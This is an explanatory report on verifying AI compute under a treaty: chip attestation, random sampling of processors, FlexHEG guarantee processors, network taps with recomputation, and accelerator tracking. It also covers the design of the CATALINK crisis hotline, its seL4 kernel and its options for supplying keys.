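The 6502 is far too slow for AI. It executes roughly 300,000 instructions a second, so it would need at least a century to match what an accelerator performing 10^15 operations a second does in one second. The inspector could at most use such a chip for a small job, such as comparing hashes. The 6502 is fast enough for short texts, but designers of the CATALINK message device prefer a modern processor with an open design.

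### Open designs

An open design lets both sides inspect a chip's circuit design before anyone makes it. OpenTitan, a project started by Google and several partners, publishes the design of a complete security chip that can check a computer's firmware and sign measurements. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a similar design that chip makers can build into a data-centre processor or GPU. Gloria Z says she was pessimistic about open chip designs until she saw companies pursuing and supporting projects like these.

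With an open design, an inspector does not have to trust the designer's word, and a laboratory can compare a finished chip with the published design. But an open design does not show that the factory followed it, and somebody still has to install and certify the keys. It also covers only a small part of the machine. An open security block inside a GPU can correctly sign the hash of the GPU's firmware while the design of the other 80 billion transistors remains secret.

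### Chips from each side's own factories

Each government could make its own chips. This works well for a message device, because each leader's staff can use a device they built themselves and need only agree on how the two devices communicate. It does not work at an inspected site, where both sides depend on the same machine. The inspector cannot trust reports from a chip made by the inspected company's country, and the company has to worry about hidden messages and kill switches in a chip made by the inspector's country.

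Few countries could make competitive accelerators. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. A small security chip is much easier to make because older factories can produce it, and its coarser features also make it easier to examine.

### Destroying a random sample

Suppose the company orders 1,280 processors for its 1,250 servers, and the inspector picks 30 for a laboratory to take apart. If someone has altered every processor, one careful examination is enough to detect it. If someone has altered only 128 of them, the chance that all 30 samples are clean is about 4 per cent. The inspector therefore has a good chance of catching the tampering, provided that the laboratory can recognise an altered chip.

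A cheat who needs fewer chips is much harder to catch. Thirteen altered processors would control 104 accelerators, about 1 per cent of the site, and these could reach the proposed treaty's threshold in under four months. A sample of 30 processors would miss all 13 about 73 per cent of the time. To cut that to 5 per cent, the inspector would have to destroy about 320 processors, so the company would have to buy 1,570 to have enough left to fill its servers.

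Neither side should be able to steer the choice. Each can write down a secret number and give the other a hash of it. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers, add them, and use the remainder after dividing by 1,280 to pick a processor. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The processors have to stay in sealed crates under joint guard from before the draw until they go into the servers, or the company could swap them after the draw.

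Ansari cites a proposed scale for AI audits that includes destructive hardware tests only at its highest level, which its creators say is not yet feasible.

### Two signatures from rival makers

The last option follows Simmons in requiring more than one signer. The inspector accepts a server's report only if chips from two rival makers sign the same measurement. If, for illustration, the company has a 10 per cent chance of being able to forge each chip's report, and the two risks are independent, its chance of being able to forge both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

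The gain disappears if both chips have the same weakness. If a shared flaw accounts for the whole 10 per cent, anyone who can forge one chip's report can also forge the other's.

| Source of each chip's 10% risk | Chance of forging both reports |
|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 1% |
| Half from a shared flaw | About 5% |
| Entirely from a shared flaw | 10% |

Chips from different makers share flaws often enough to be a concern. TEE.fail extracted keys from both Intel and AMD machines because both encrypt memory in the same predictable way. Choosing makers from rival countries would help against pressure from one government, but it would not guarantee different designs. AMD licensed its processor technology to a Chinese joint venture in the 2010s, and chips descended from that technology might share some of AMD's old flaws. Two companies might also use the same factory or the same open security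 block.

The second chip must also observe the software directly. TEE.fail paired a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA one, but the evidence was worthless because the GPU could not check the program sending it work.

Using two signing chips instead of one increases the risk of leaks and outages. If both chips can read the company's weights, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is 19 per cent. The company should therefore give the second chip access only to what it needs to measure. A chip that measures only firmware doesn't need the weights. If each chip is out of order 2 per cent of the time, about 4 per cent of servers will lack a complete report on any given day, and the states have to agree on what happens to those servers.

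| Option | Main benefit to the inspector | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Old processors | A trap aimed at this use is very unlikely | That the chips are genuine |
| Open designs | Both sides can read the circuit | The factory and whoever certifies the keys |
| Chips made by her own side | Her government controls the design and keys | Her own suppliers, if the company accepts the chips at all |
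| Destroying a random sample | She can catch widespread alterations | The laboratory, the design files and the guards |
| Two rival signers | One dishonest maker cannot forge a report alone | That the two chips share no flaw and that each makes its own measurement |

The options work better together. Each government could make a small security chip from an open design in an older factory and let the other side destroy randomly chosen samples to inspect them. Every server would carry one chip from each government. Both chips would hash the server's firmware as it starts and sign the result, and the inspector would require both signatures. Neither government would depend on the other's root key for evidence about the firmware. The processors and accelerators would still be ordinary commercial chips, and the inspector would still need their makers' reports for everything that runs on them after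 start-up.

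## Finding computation that nobody has attested

The company can break the agreement even if every server at the site carries a security chip from each government and every report the inspector receives is genuine. On a server with eight accelerators, it can give six to a confidential virtual machine that runs the approved model and two to another virtual machine that trains a forbidden one. The approved machine's report is true, and the inspector never asks the other machine for one because she doesn't know it exists. The two security chips sign the usual firmware because the server starts the same way whatever it runs afterwards.

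The company could also wheel in a rack of accelerators that never entered her register. In both cases, a small diversion is enough.

One per cent of the site is 100 accelerators, which together perform 10^17 operations a second. The time they need to reach the proposed treaty's strict threshold is:

`10^24 operations ÷ 10^17 operations per second = 10^7 seconds`

That is about 116 days. Real jobs don't keep chips fully busy, and at 40 per cent of full speed the same work would take about 290 days. Either way, the inspector has to spend months accounting for more than 99 per cent of what the site does.

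### Sampling the declared jobs

The company could declare every job it runs and let the inspector have some of them run again. This is called recomputation. Someone gives the declared model the declared input and sees whether the declared output comes back. Repeating every job would take a second site, but she can choose jobs at random. If a fraction f of the declarations is false and she checks n of them, her chance of finding at least one false declaration is:

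`1 − (1 − f)^n`

If a fraction f of the company's declarations are false, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on an honest job, and the chance that all n checks do is (1 − f)^n. If 1 per cent of declarations are false and an inspector makes 300 checks, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so she catches the company about 95 per cent of the time.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
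|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stresses that the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site, so three hundred work as well for ten million jobs as for ten thousand. The formula does assume that a check always exposes a false declaration. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might invent results that look right when an inspector repeats only part of the work, so the inspector would need further tests to catch them.

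None of this finds a job that the company never declared, because she draws only from the list of declared jobs. If all the declared jobs are honest, f is zero, and the formula gives zero however large n is. Even if she recomputed every job on the list, she would learn nothing about the 100 accelerators that were running undeclared jobs.

### Adding up the site's capacity

To find undeclared work, she has to compare what the company declared with what the site could have done. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one day, 10,000 accelerators provide 240,000 accelerator-hours. Suppose the company declares 40 million requests, and recomputing a sample shows that each needs 20 seconds of one accelerator's time on average. The requests then account for about 222,000 hours and leave 18,000, or 7.4 per cent. If hidden work filled that gap every day, it would reach the threshold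 in about 16 days. But the gap may have an innocent explanation, since accelerators break down, wait for data and receive fewer requests at night.

Electricity meters can help the inspector decide, because a busy accelerator draws much more power than an idle one. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: the declared jobs seem to run too slowly, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the pattern of power use doesn't fit them. But detecting a small hidden load requires precise predictions of the power the declared jobs need. If each accelerator draws 1.2 kilowatts, the site's accelerators draw 12 megawatts and the hidden 100 draw 120 kilowatts. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A load like that would be obvious in an empty warehouse, but it is only about 1 per cent of the total at the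 inspector's site, so she would miss it if her predictions were accurate only to within 3 per cent.

Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection but found no published study of how often it raises false alarms. Programs that classify jobs from power use, network traffic and similar signals have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against a company that disguises its work.

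Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of accelerators over several months, which is easier than what the strict treaty requires. They expect smaller jobs to fall within the sensors' margin of error. A hundred accelerators running for 116 days would be far below their cut-off and still perform 10^24 operations.

### Building the check into the hardware

The most direct way to get a complete record is to make the chips keep it. Baker and colleagues describe accelerators whose secure boot would stay permanently on and load only firmware that certifies every job, so the company could not leave a job out. However, the chip that did the work would also certify it, and makers design these chips mainly for speed. An update usually cannot repair a flaw in the circuits, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' estimate. At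 the same price, replacing the accelerators at the inspector's site would cost $300 million.

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) assign record-keeping to a separate chip, a small guarantee processor with a published design. It sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, where it can monitor the data and instructions going in and out, and it signs a receipt for each piece of work. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports that expand on it.

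Guarantee processors can combine their receipts. If three accelerators contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^20 operations to a model, their guarantee processors can jointly certify that the model took fewer than 10^21, which gives the inspector the information she needs without revealing the exact figures. Idle accelerators can get receipts too, so the company can prove that it ran no forbidden training on its 10,000 accelerators by showing that the receipts cover all of their time and that no receipt belongs to a forbidden run. The company could not hide work in a second virtual machine, because the guarantee processor would issue receipts for that work as well.

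For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an interlock through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the accelerator. The guarantee processors encrypt traffic between accelerators and control the keys, so they can identify which accelerators are working together, and an accelerator outside the declared group cannot read the data it receives. This encryption would use roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network and 3 per cent for the fast links between GPUs. Encrypting traffic to the accelerator's own memory would use 11 per cent.

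Both chips have to sit inside a secure enclosure, or the company could bypass the guarantee processor. One design puts a fine conducting mesh in the walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then wipes its keys. The device could also destroy the accelerator, for instance by discharging a large capacitor into it. The inspector only wants to know what the company has done, so it is enough if her staff can see afterwards that someone broke in. Self-destruction matters when an agreement has to prevent future misuse.

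Cooling makes the enclosure hard to build. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure needs air or liquid cooling that leaves no opening for a probe. Repairs are also a problem, because ideally nobody would open the enclosure once it is closed. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the others can keep running when one fails.

The word "flexible" refers to the rules, which authorised parties can change by updating the guarantee processor's software. Depending on the agreement, the owner alone or a quorum of states could hold that power. The device could also require regular updates, for example every three months, and block the accelerator when one is overdue.

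Dalrymple's original, more ambitious vision was that the devices would enforce the agreed rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect whether someone means to repair a security flaw or exploit it. Nobody could justify trusting the enclosures completely until they had been widely used, so inspectors would still have to visit and would need a list of owners and locations. Governments might also see chip-enforced rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

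FlexHEG therefore depends on two rival states accepting the same guarantee processor, despite doubts about chip makers, and on an enclosure that resists tampering. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much passing everything through it would reduce performance. The encryption estimates cover only part of that reduction because they leave out delays.

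A company could also split a system into several smaller models that each stay under a limit. The guarantee processors could not easily detect that the models were parts of one system, although Petrie and colleagues expect the split to make the system less capable.

FlexHEG is also a long way from deployment. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with the system built in would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which could be possible only by adding parts to existing servers. The most promising candidate is the network card, because it already handles traffic between servers and the owner can swap it. They mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. In April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

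### Building the check around the hardware

Cankaya would monitor the cables and leave the accelerators as they are. The company would group its servers into pods of a few hundred accelerators, and each pod would connect to the outside through a monitored link. The inspector's site might have 40 pods of 250 accelerators each.

A network tap on each link hashes all the traffic, including customers' requests, the model's answers and the files that engineers load. The inspector receives only the hashes. The company keeps the traffic and a list describing each part of it. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the company must feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers on its own premises. Those computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared job and compare the results. If everything matches, they release little more than a confirmation,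 so the weights stay as well hidden as in Attestable Audits.

Here the inspector samples the traffic itself, so the company no longer decides what is on the list. A hidden job that sends anything through the link produces hashes that the company will have to explain. If the company cannot supply the data behind a hash, it fails the check outright. If the recomputed answer differs, the declaration may have been false or the equipment may have malfunctioned, and the two sides must investigate.

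Cankaya argues that neither side needs to trust a chip made by the other, because each can check the other's devices with its own. If the company suspects that the inspector's tap leaks secrets, it can use an optical splitter, in which two strands of glass fibre touch, to get a copy of everything the tap sends out. The company has the same traffic as the tap, so it can calculate the same hashes and spot any additional data.

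The tap's light could still carry a hidden message in its timing or colour. The company therefore turns the light into an electrical signal and back before the hashes leave, and sends them on at random times. A second splitter returns a copy of the hashes to the inspector's device, which checks that the company has not altered them.

The isolated computers follow the same principle. The company, the inspector and a third party each supply a set. All three sets receive identical data, and nothing leaves them unless their answers agree. For the heavy calculations, the inspector can use a commercial accelerator she doesn't trust. A small computer that she does trust gives the accelerator the declared input but withholds the declared output, so a rigged accelerator cannot fake a matching result.

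Both sides then need to examine only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, which contain no logic. Cankaya considers this far more realistic than FlexHEG's shared processor and wants researchers to give such processors much lower priority. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

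### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation works best when running an honest job again gives exactly the same result, but with AI models it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. A model performs billions of additions, and its software may order them differently when it handles 16 requests at once instead of eight.

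Cankaya would have the company record everything that affects the order of the arithmetic: the type of accelerator, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divides the model among accelerators, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a service runs, and it is a single number. With this record, the inspector's computers can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with software that is not yet efficient.

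Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. They are slow, but with sampling, only some of the computation needs to be proved. Research that Cankaya cites suggests that one GPU could produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in about 13 minutes, so three GPUs could produce 300 in about a day. If the trend in that research continues, each proof might take about ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. However, these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown that they can efficiently reproduce an accelerator's rounding.

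### What could get past the taps

The whole design assumes that nothing enters or leaves a pod except through its tap. Guards or cameras have to watch the cables and everyone who touches the equipment. Sensors have to detect radio signals and sound, and filters have to keep messages out of the power lines. Cankaya thinks that keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than closing them completely.

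At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a 1,000-gigabyte model would take about 250 years, while a 3,000-character page of text would take 24 seconds. The company could not export a forbidden model at this rate, but it could send questions to one and read the answers.

A training run that stays inside one pod is also hard to see. The tap records traffic on the pod's outside connection but not between its accelerators, and Cankaya says that monitoring training would need larger pods or much faster taps. A pod of 250 accelerators could reach the threshold in 46 days, but it would answer hardly any customers in that time, so an inspector who compared its traffic with its capacity would notice. A company that took a few accelerators from every pod would be harder to catch. It would have to export the finished model through a tap, but if that export made up a ten-thousandth of the traffic, 300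 random checks would miss it 97 per cent of the time. The inspector would do better to examine every large outgoing file.

Memory checks can also expose a hidden job. The inspector fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it and times the replies. A job still occupying memory leaves too little room for the data, so the machine has to fetch some pieces from elsewhere. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while another server's memory takes between 1,000 and 2,000 nanoseconds and a very fast solid-state disk takes about 3,000. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, during which the accelerators could do nothing else. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network, and treats it as optional.

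Cankaya argues that, despite all these gaps, being caught even once would be unacceptable to a government that wants to stay in the agreement, so the checks need only make cheating too risky. This is persuasive if everyone can recognise cheating. A mismatched hash could come from a deliberate swap or from a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, and a government that cheated would always claim the mismatch was accidental. Cankaya accepts that the two sides must measure how often equipment fails without tampering and agree beforehand on how to investigate.

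The design is a working draft, published to invite corrections. The complete system does not exist yet, though many of its parts do. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 commercial devices to tap and record traffic at its exchange in Frankfurt. Cankaya wants the system to be deployable within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Engineers have yet to test whether it can meet these targets.

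Cankaya's approach suits the inspector better for now, because the company already owns its accelerators and she can post guards. FlexHEG would eventually give her a better view of what happens inside a pod. The two approaches overlap, since a guarantee processor in a network card would monitor much the same traffic as a tap. Baker and colleagues list FlexHEG as an example of a network tap.

### Sites the inspector has never visited

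Taps and meters at the site cannot detect accelerators somewhere else. A hundred accelerators would fit in two of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks and could run in an ordinary office building, where their heat and electricity use would attract little attention.

The best technical way to find unattested computation is to track accelerators from manufacture to destruction. Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of a random sample. If factories had shipped a million accelerators and 10,000 were missing, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing that some were missing. If only 100 were missing, the same chance would require about 30,000 checks. Baker and colleagues also suggest building accelerators that cannot run forbidden work anywhere, which would make a secret site useless. That requires tamper-proofing that nobody has yet achieved, and older accelerators would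 not have it.

Their study, which drew on interviews with 18 experts, found that the methods available soonest depend on people. It recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, all of which can expose a secret site as well as hidden work at a known one. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Methods based on chips, taps and sensors will probably remain open to evasion until after much more research and testing.

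Ansari's 2026 taxonomy of 20 mechanisms similarly finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. It rates commercial attestation as near-term, but TEEs good enough to verify AI work under a treaty as still needing research. It bases this partly on the danger of physical attacks, which remains, and partly on protected mode not supporting jobs on several GPUs, which is out of date.

Ansari argues that treaty hardware only needs to leave evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because even a state could not open and modify thousands of chips one at a time. This argument holds for microscopic changes to circuits but is weaker for stolen keys, because one key can sign reports for many machines unless the inspector keeps a register.

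| Method | Hidden work at the known site | An undeclared site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE reports | No | No | On sale, but not robust enough for a treaty |
| Recomputing declared jobs | No | No | Possible, though exact replay is still slow |
| Power meters | Only if the work is large | Only if the site is large | Ready for coarse detection |
| FlexHEG | Yes, on accelerators that have it | No, unless every accelerator has it | Needs research |
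| Network taps with recomputation | Mostly, if results leave through the tap | No | Parts exist, but not the whole system |
| Tracking accelerators from the factory | No | Yes, if enough are missing | Near-term |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Available soonest |

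## Building a message device for leaders in a crisis

A government can guard its message device, but whoever designed or made the device may have rigged it. Two Cold War cases show why it matters whether users can check for tampering.

### The 1963 link and Crypto AG

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet negotiators signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The link carried typed messages over a cable that ran through several other countries, so it needed encryption. Neither side wanted to use its own cipher machines, because the other side could have studied them.

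They used one-time tape, a long strip of random characters with an identical copy at each end. The sending machine adds each character of the tape to a character of the message, and the receiving machine subtracts it. Suppose the letters A to Z stand for 0 to 25, and the message is NO, or 13 and 14. If the next two numbers on the tape are 20 and 5, the sums are 33 and 19. Counting starts again after 25, so 33 becomes 7, and the encrypted message is HT. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every possible tape and still not know which message was sent. The numbers 1 and 5 would turn GO into HT as well, and some other pair of numbers would do the same for any other two-letter word.

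The machines were a Norwegian commercial model, and the United States supplied four sets to Moscow, which paid for them. They could be ordinary products because only the tape had to be secret. Joy of Cryptography, a textbook, recommends relying on as few secrets as possible, since each one is an assumption that may prove false. The Soviet Union prepared the tapes for its own messages and delivered them to Washington, so the government that wrote a message also made its key. The later *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union kept one-time tape and again let the American side choose the machine.

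Washington received the messages anyway, so it would have learned nothing about them by rigging the machine. A rigged machine could still have leaked the messages to a third country or recorded conversations in the room, but Soviet technicians had the machine in their own building and could take it apart.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. American and German experts had weakened the ciphers in many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA carried on until 2018.

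The customers had chosen a supplier in a neutral country. They could guard the machines and set their own keys, but neither precaution helped, because the weakness was in the cipher. A weak cipher's output can look as random as a strong one's, so daily use would not have exposed the problem. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company.

### The parts of CATALINK

Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, proposed a modern hotline at a workshop at Stanford University in January 2019. According to *Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse, 2019), Gmail and the systems around it run on about two billion lines of code, which large teams keep reasonably safe by finding and repairing flaws. Grosse thought this approach unsuitable for a nuclear hotline, which may get no second chance, and wanted something closer to a late-1970s computer, with so little code that experts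 could read all of it. Hostile governments would review the same code until each was willing to run software that the other had written.

A second workshop in October 2019 turned his idea into a specification. *Last Chance* (2020), published by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, contains that specification. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, now runs the project with money and political support from the Swiss and German governments. CATALINK would add to existing hotlines without replacing them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and not all of the 36 possible pairs have a direct line.

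The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* describes three components. The Puck is a small computer on which a leader or an aide writes, encrypts and reads messages. The Broker, which was not in the 2020 design, takes the encrypted message from the Puck and chooses a route for it. The ROCCS (Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System) is a network of relays that would always be on and could use cables, satellites or several kinds of radio. Only the Puck handles readable text, so a hostile relay can delay or discard a message but can't read it.

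### The specification, choice by choice

The Puck's processor would use RISC-V, a published instruction set that anyone may build chips for without paying for a licence. A government could design its own chip or pick an open design, then have it made in a factory it trusts. This reduces the risk of a foreign manufacturer adding a hidden circuit.

Open hardware is slower, but this hardly matters for a device that sends a page of text. Minnich (2020), in *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted*, compares a $1,000 open RISC-V board with a $30 board for an ordinary PC that was nearly ten times as powerful. The PC board therefore gave about 300 times as much computing power per dollar.

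Ron Minnich, a Google engineer, points out that a single small chip on a modern board can hold 1,000 times as much firmware as a whole 1980s board. Manufacturers show the source code only to people who sign strict confidentiality agreements, and someone could alter the firmware while the board is being built or shipped. The Puck would use oreboot, open firmware written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, and secure boot that starts from a component nobody can modify.

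The kernel would be seL4, which isolates programs from one another. If an attacker took over the software that draws text on the screen, seL4 should still stop that software from reading the encryption keys. Its developers have proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires.

The Puck would encrypt messages with symmetric keys that officials exchange in person before any crisis. Because the keys never cross a network, an attacker cannot intercept them or set up a separate exchange with each side, as happens in the relay attacks on attested channels. Symmetric encryption is also much less vulnerable to a future quantum computer than public-key methods are.

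The specification lets each sender choose the cipher for its own messages. AES-256-GCM would be one option, but it is an American standard, and another government might fear a hidden weakness like the ones in Crypto AG's machines. If one side chooses badly, outsiders may be able to read its messages, but the other side's replies are still encrypted with the cipher that side chose. This resembles the 1963 arrangement, in which each side made the tapes for its own messages.

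Every permitted cipher must also detect changes to a message, which a one-time tape does not do. An attacker who guesses that HT stands for NO can move the first letter back seven places and send on AT. The receiving machine, using the same tape numbers, decrypts this as GO. The ciphers in the specification attach a short tag computed from the key and the whole message, so the receiving Puck would reject the altered version.

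Each direction needs its own key. Most of these ciphers require a fresh nonce for every message, and Trail of Bits' *Friends don’t let friends reuse IVs* (2024) warns that a repeated one can expose messages or even the key. If both leaders used the same key and cipher and numbered their messages from 1, their first messages would have the same nonce. This is like using the same stretch of tape twice. With the tape numbers 20 and 5, NO becomes HT and GO becomes AT. Subtracting AT from HT removes the tape and leaves 7 and 0, so an eavesdropper learns that the first letters of the original words are seven places apart and the second letters are the same.

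Finally, the user would log in with a password and a security key, a small device that proves its presence by signing a challenge. A thief who stole the Puck or learned the password would still need the security key.

*Hotline Cryptography*, Grosse's detailed paper on the encryption, mentions that officials who have to communicate with partners they don't fully trust sometimes use obsolete cipher machines, because losing one to an enemy would not be a catastrophe. An open design could replace this practice. The device would reveal even less if captured, provided that its owner could erase the keys.

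### What exists so far

*Last Chance* estimated in 2020 that a first prototype would take 12 months and cost $10 million to $12 million. The relay network was supposed to serve nine to 14 states after two years.

Much less than that has been built. Grosse's public code repository, n2vi's *hotline*, contains two programs, one that handles messages on the Puck and one for the network, along with descriptions of two protocols. The code has exchanged a few messages but, according to the repository, is a long way from a product. There is no public sign of a finished Puck or a working ROCCS. In December 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) still called CATALINK a blueprint, and in February 2026 it held a workshop on crisis communications in Geneva. The European Leadership Network describes the project as past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate.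 That is fair if evaluation means studying the design and the code, but the states' engineers have no device to test.

Some of the parts are further along. RISC-V chips are on sale, and seL4 runs in military systems and in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO. At a hacker conference in 2021, the American military research agency DARPA invited people to break into a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

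### What the seL4 proof covers

By a common rule of thumb, programmers leave one to three bugs in every 1,000 lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies this rule to ordinary operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines and therefore probably thousands of bugs. By the same rule, a kernel the size of seL4, with 12,000 lines, would have 12 to 36 bugs, any of which might expose a leader's messages.

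Testing might miss bugs because a hotline gets so little use. A speaker at the 2019 workshop said of such systems, "You send one packet every five years, but it had better get there." A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. The developers of the seL4 kernel wrote a precise specification and a computer-checked proof that the code always follows it. The first version took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Further proofs show that a correctly configured seL4 keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data.

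seL4's proof for RISC-V became stronger after the CATALINK specification appeared. In May 2021, RISC-V International (2021) announced that the proof now covered the compiled program, so users need not trust the compiler. seL4's developers later extended the proof to confidentiality.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust. The proof assumes that about 1,200 lines of start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code are correct, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. It does not rule out timing leaks. It also assumes that no attached device writes directly into memory where it shouldn't. This matters for the Puck because keyboard and screen controllers often write to memory directly, so its builders would have to verify the software that controls them. That should be feasible for small programs. Heiser describes a network driver for an seL4-based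 system that has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version, and a second-year student wrote it.

The choice of chip also affects whether the kernel's proof applies. seL4's *Verified Configurations* includes RISC-V only in its 64-bit form, while the 2020 specification suggests a 32-bit processor to save space and power. A Puck with a 32-bit RISC-V chip would therefore run a version of the kernel without the proof. The current proof also covers only a single processor core, which is enough for a text device.

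Even a perfect kernel would run a bad message program. If the program dropped the word "not" from a sentence, seL4 would protect the altered sentence just as it would the original. The designers therefore want the Puck to have no automatic spelling correction. They would also have to prove the message program correct or check it very thoroughly, which its small size should make easier.

The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. If the hardware is faulty or someone can make it misbehave, Heiser writes, "all bets are off". For example, a processor could run seL4 exactly as specified until a hidden circuit switched on and copied the keys.

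### Ten minutes for one message

*Last Chance* estimates that about ten minutes would pass between the sender turning on the Puck and the other leader reading the message. This assumes a slow radio link and a receiving Puck that is already on, with an operator beside it. The paper gives only a total, but the time for a 150-word message might divide roughly as follows.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
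| The sender's Puck starts and checks its software, and the user logs in | 1 |
| The user types the message | 3 |
| The Puck encrypts it, the Broker picks a route and the ROCCS carries it | 1 |
| The receiving Puck checks the tag, decrypts the message and returns a receipt | Almost none |
| A translator produces a first version | 4 |
| The other leader reads it | 1 |

A 150-word message in Russian takes about 2,000 bytes, because the usual encoding uses two bytes for each Cyrillic letter. A radio link running at 300 bits per second would need 54 seconds to send the message and its encryption data.

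A question and its answer would take 20 minutes, not counting time to think. A missile launched from Russia can reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from India can reach Pakistan much sooner. The designers therefore suggest agreeing on a set of messages in advance, such as "I intend to stand down", and translating them in peacetime. Each message could be represented by a single number, so nobody would have to type or translate it, and it would take about two or three minutes instead of ten. But an eavesdropper could infer from an unusually short encrypted message that a leader had sent one of the agreed phrases. The Puck could prevent this by making every message the same length, but then every message would take the full 54 seconds.

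If encrypted traffic appeared only when leaders were talking, anyone watching the network could see that a crisis had begun. The ROCCS would therefore carry a constant stream of encrypted data, most of it meaningless.

The receipt shows only that the other Puck has decrypted the message; the leader may not have read it. If no receipt comes back, the sender cannot tell whether the relays have failed or nobody has switched on the other device. The designers want governments to agree beforehand on how quickly each side should respond, and to test the link every day.

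### Three ways to supply the keys

The choice between one-time pads (the digital form of one-time tape), symmetric ciphers and public-key exchange depends on how much the leaders will send. If each leader sends 500 messages a year, including a daily test, and each message is 2,000 bytes, the total is a million bytes a year in each direction. The paper tape of 1963 held about ten characters to the inch, so a year's key for one direction would have been 2.5 kilometres long.

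Over ten years, the two directions together would need 20 million bytes of pad. Detecting altered messages would use about 32 more bytes per message, or 320,000 in all. A symmetric cipher needs only two 32-byte keys for the same period. Public-key exchange doesn't require delivering keys in secret, but setting up each new key takes transmission time. With the medium-strength version of ML-KEM, an American standard meant to resist quantum computers, the two sides exchange a total of 2,272 bytes before they share a key.

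| | One-time pad | Symmetric cipher | Public-key exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret material to deliver for ten years | 20.3 million bytes | 64 bytes | None |
| How it reaches the other side | A courier with a memory card | On paper, at a meeting | Public keys can travel openly, but someone has to vouch for them |
| Time to send one message at 300 bits per second | About 54 seconds | About 54 seconds | About 115 seconds with a new key |
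| What ends its life | The pad runs out | Someone steals the key or finds a flaw in the cipher | New mathematics or a large quantum computer |

A one-time pad is the only option that new mathematics cannot break, and a pad of 20 million bytes would fit on the cheapest memory card. But each side would have to plug a card prepared by its adversary into its leader's device, and the card might carry malicious software. The best reason to prefer the symmetric cipher is that it avoids this risk, because an aide can read its 32-byte key from a sheet of paper and type it in as 64 characters. The Institute for Security and Technology also describes the keys as characters that someone enters into the device.

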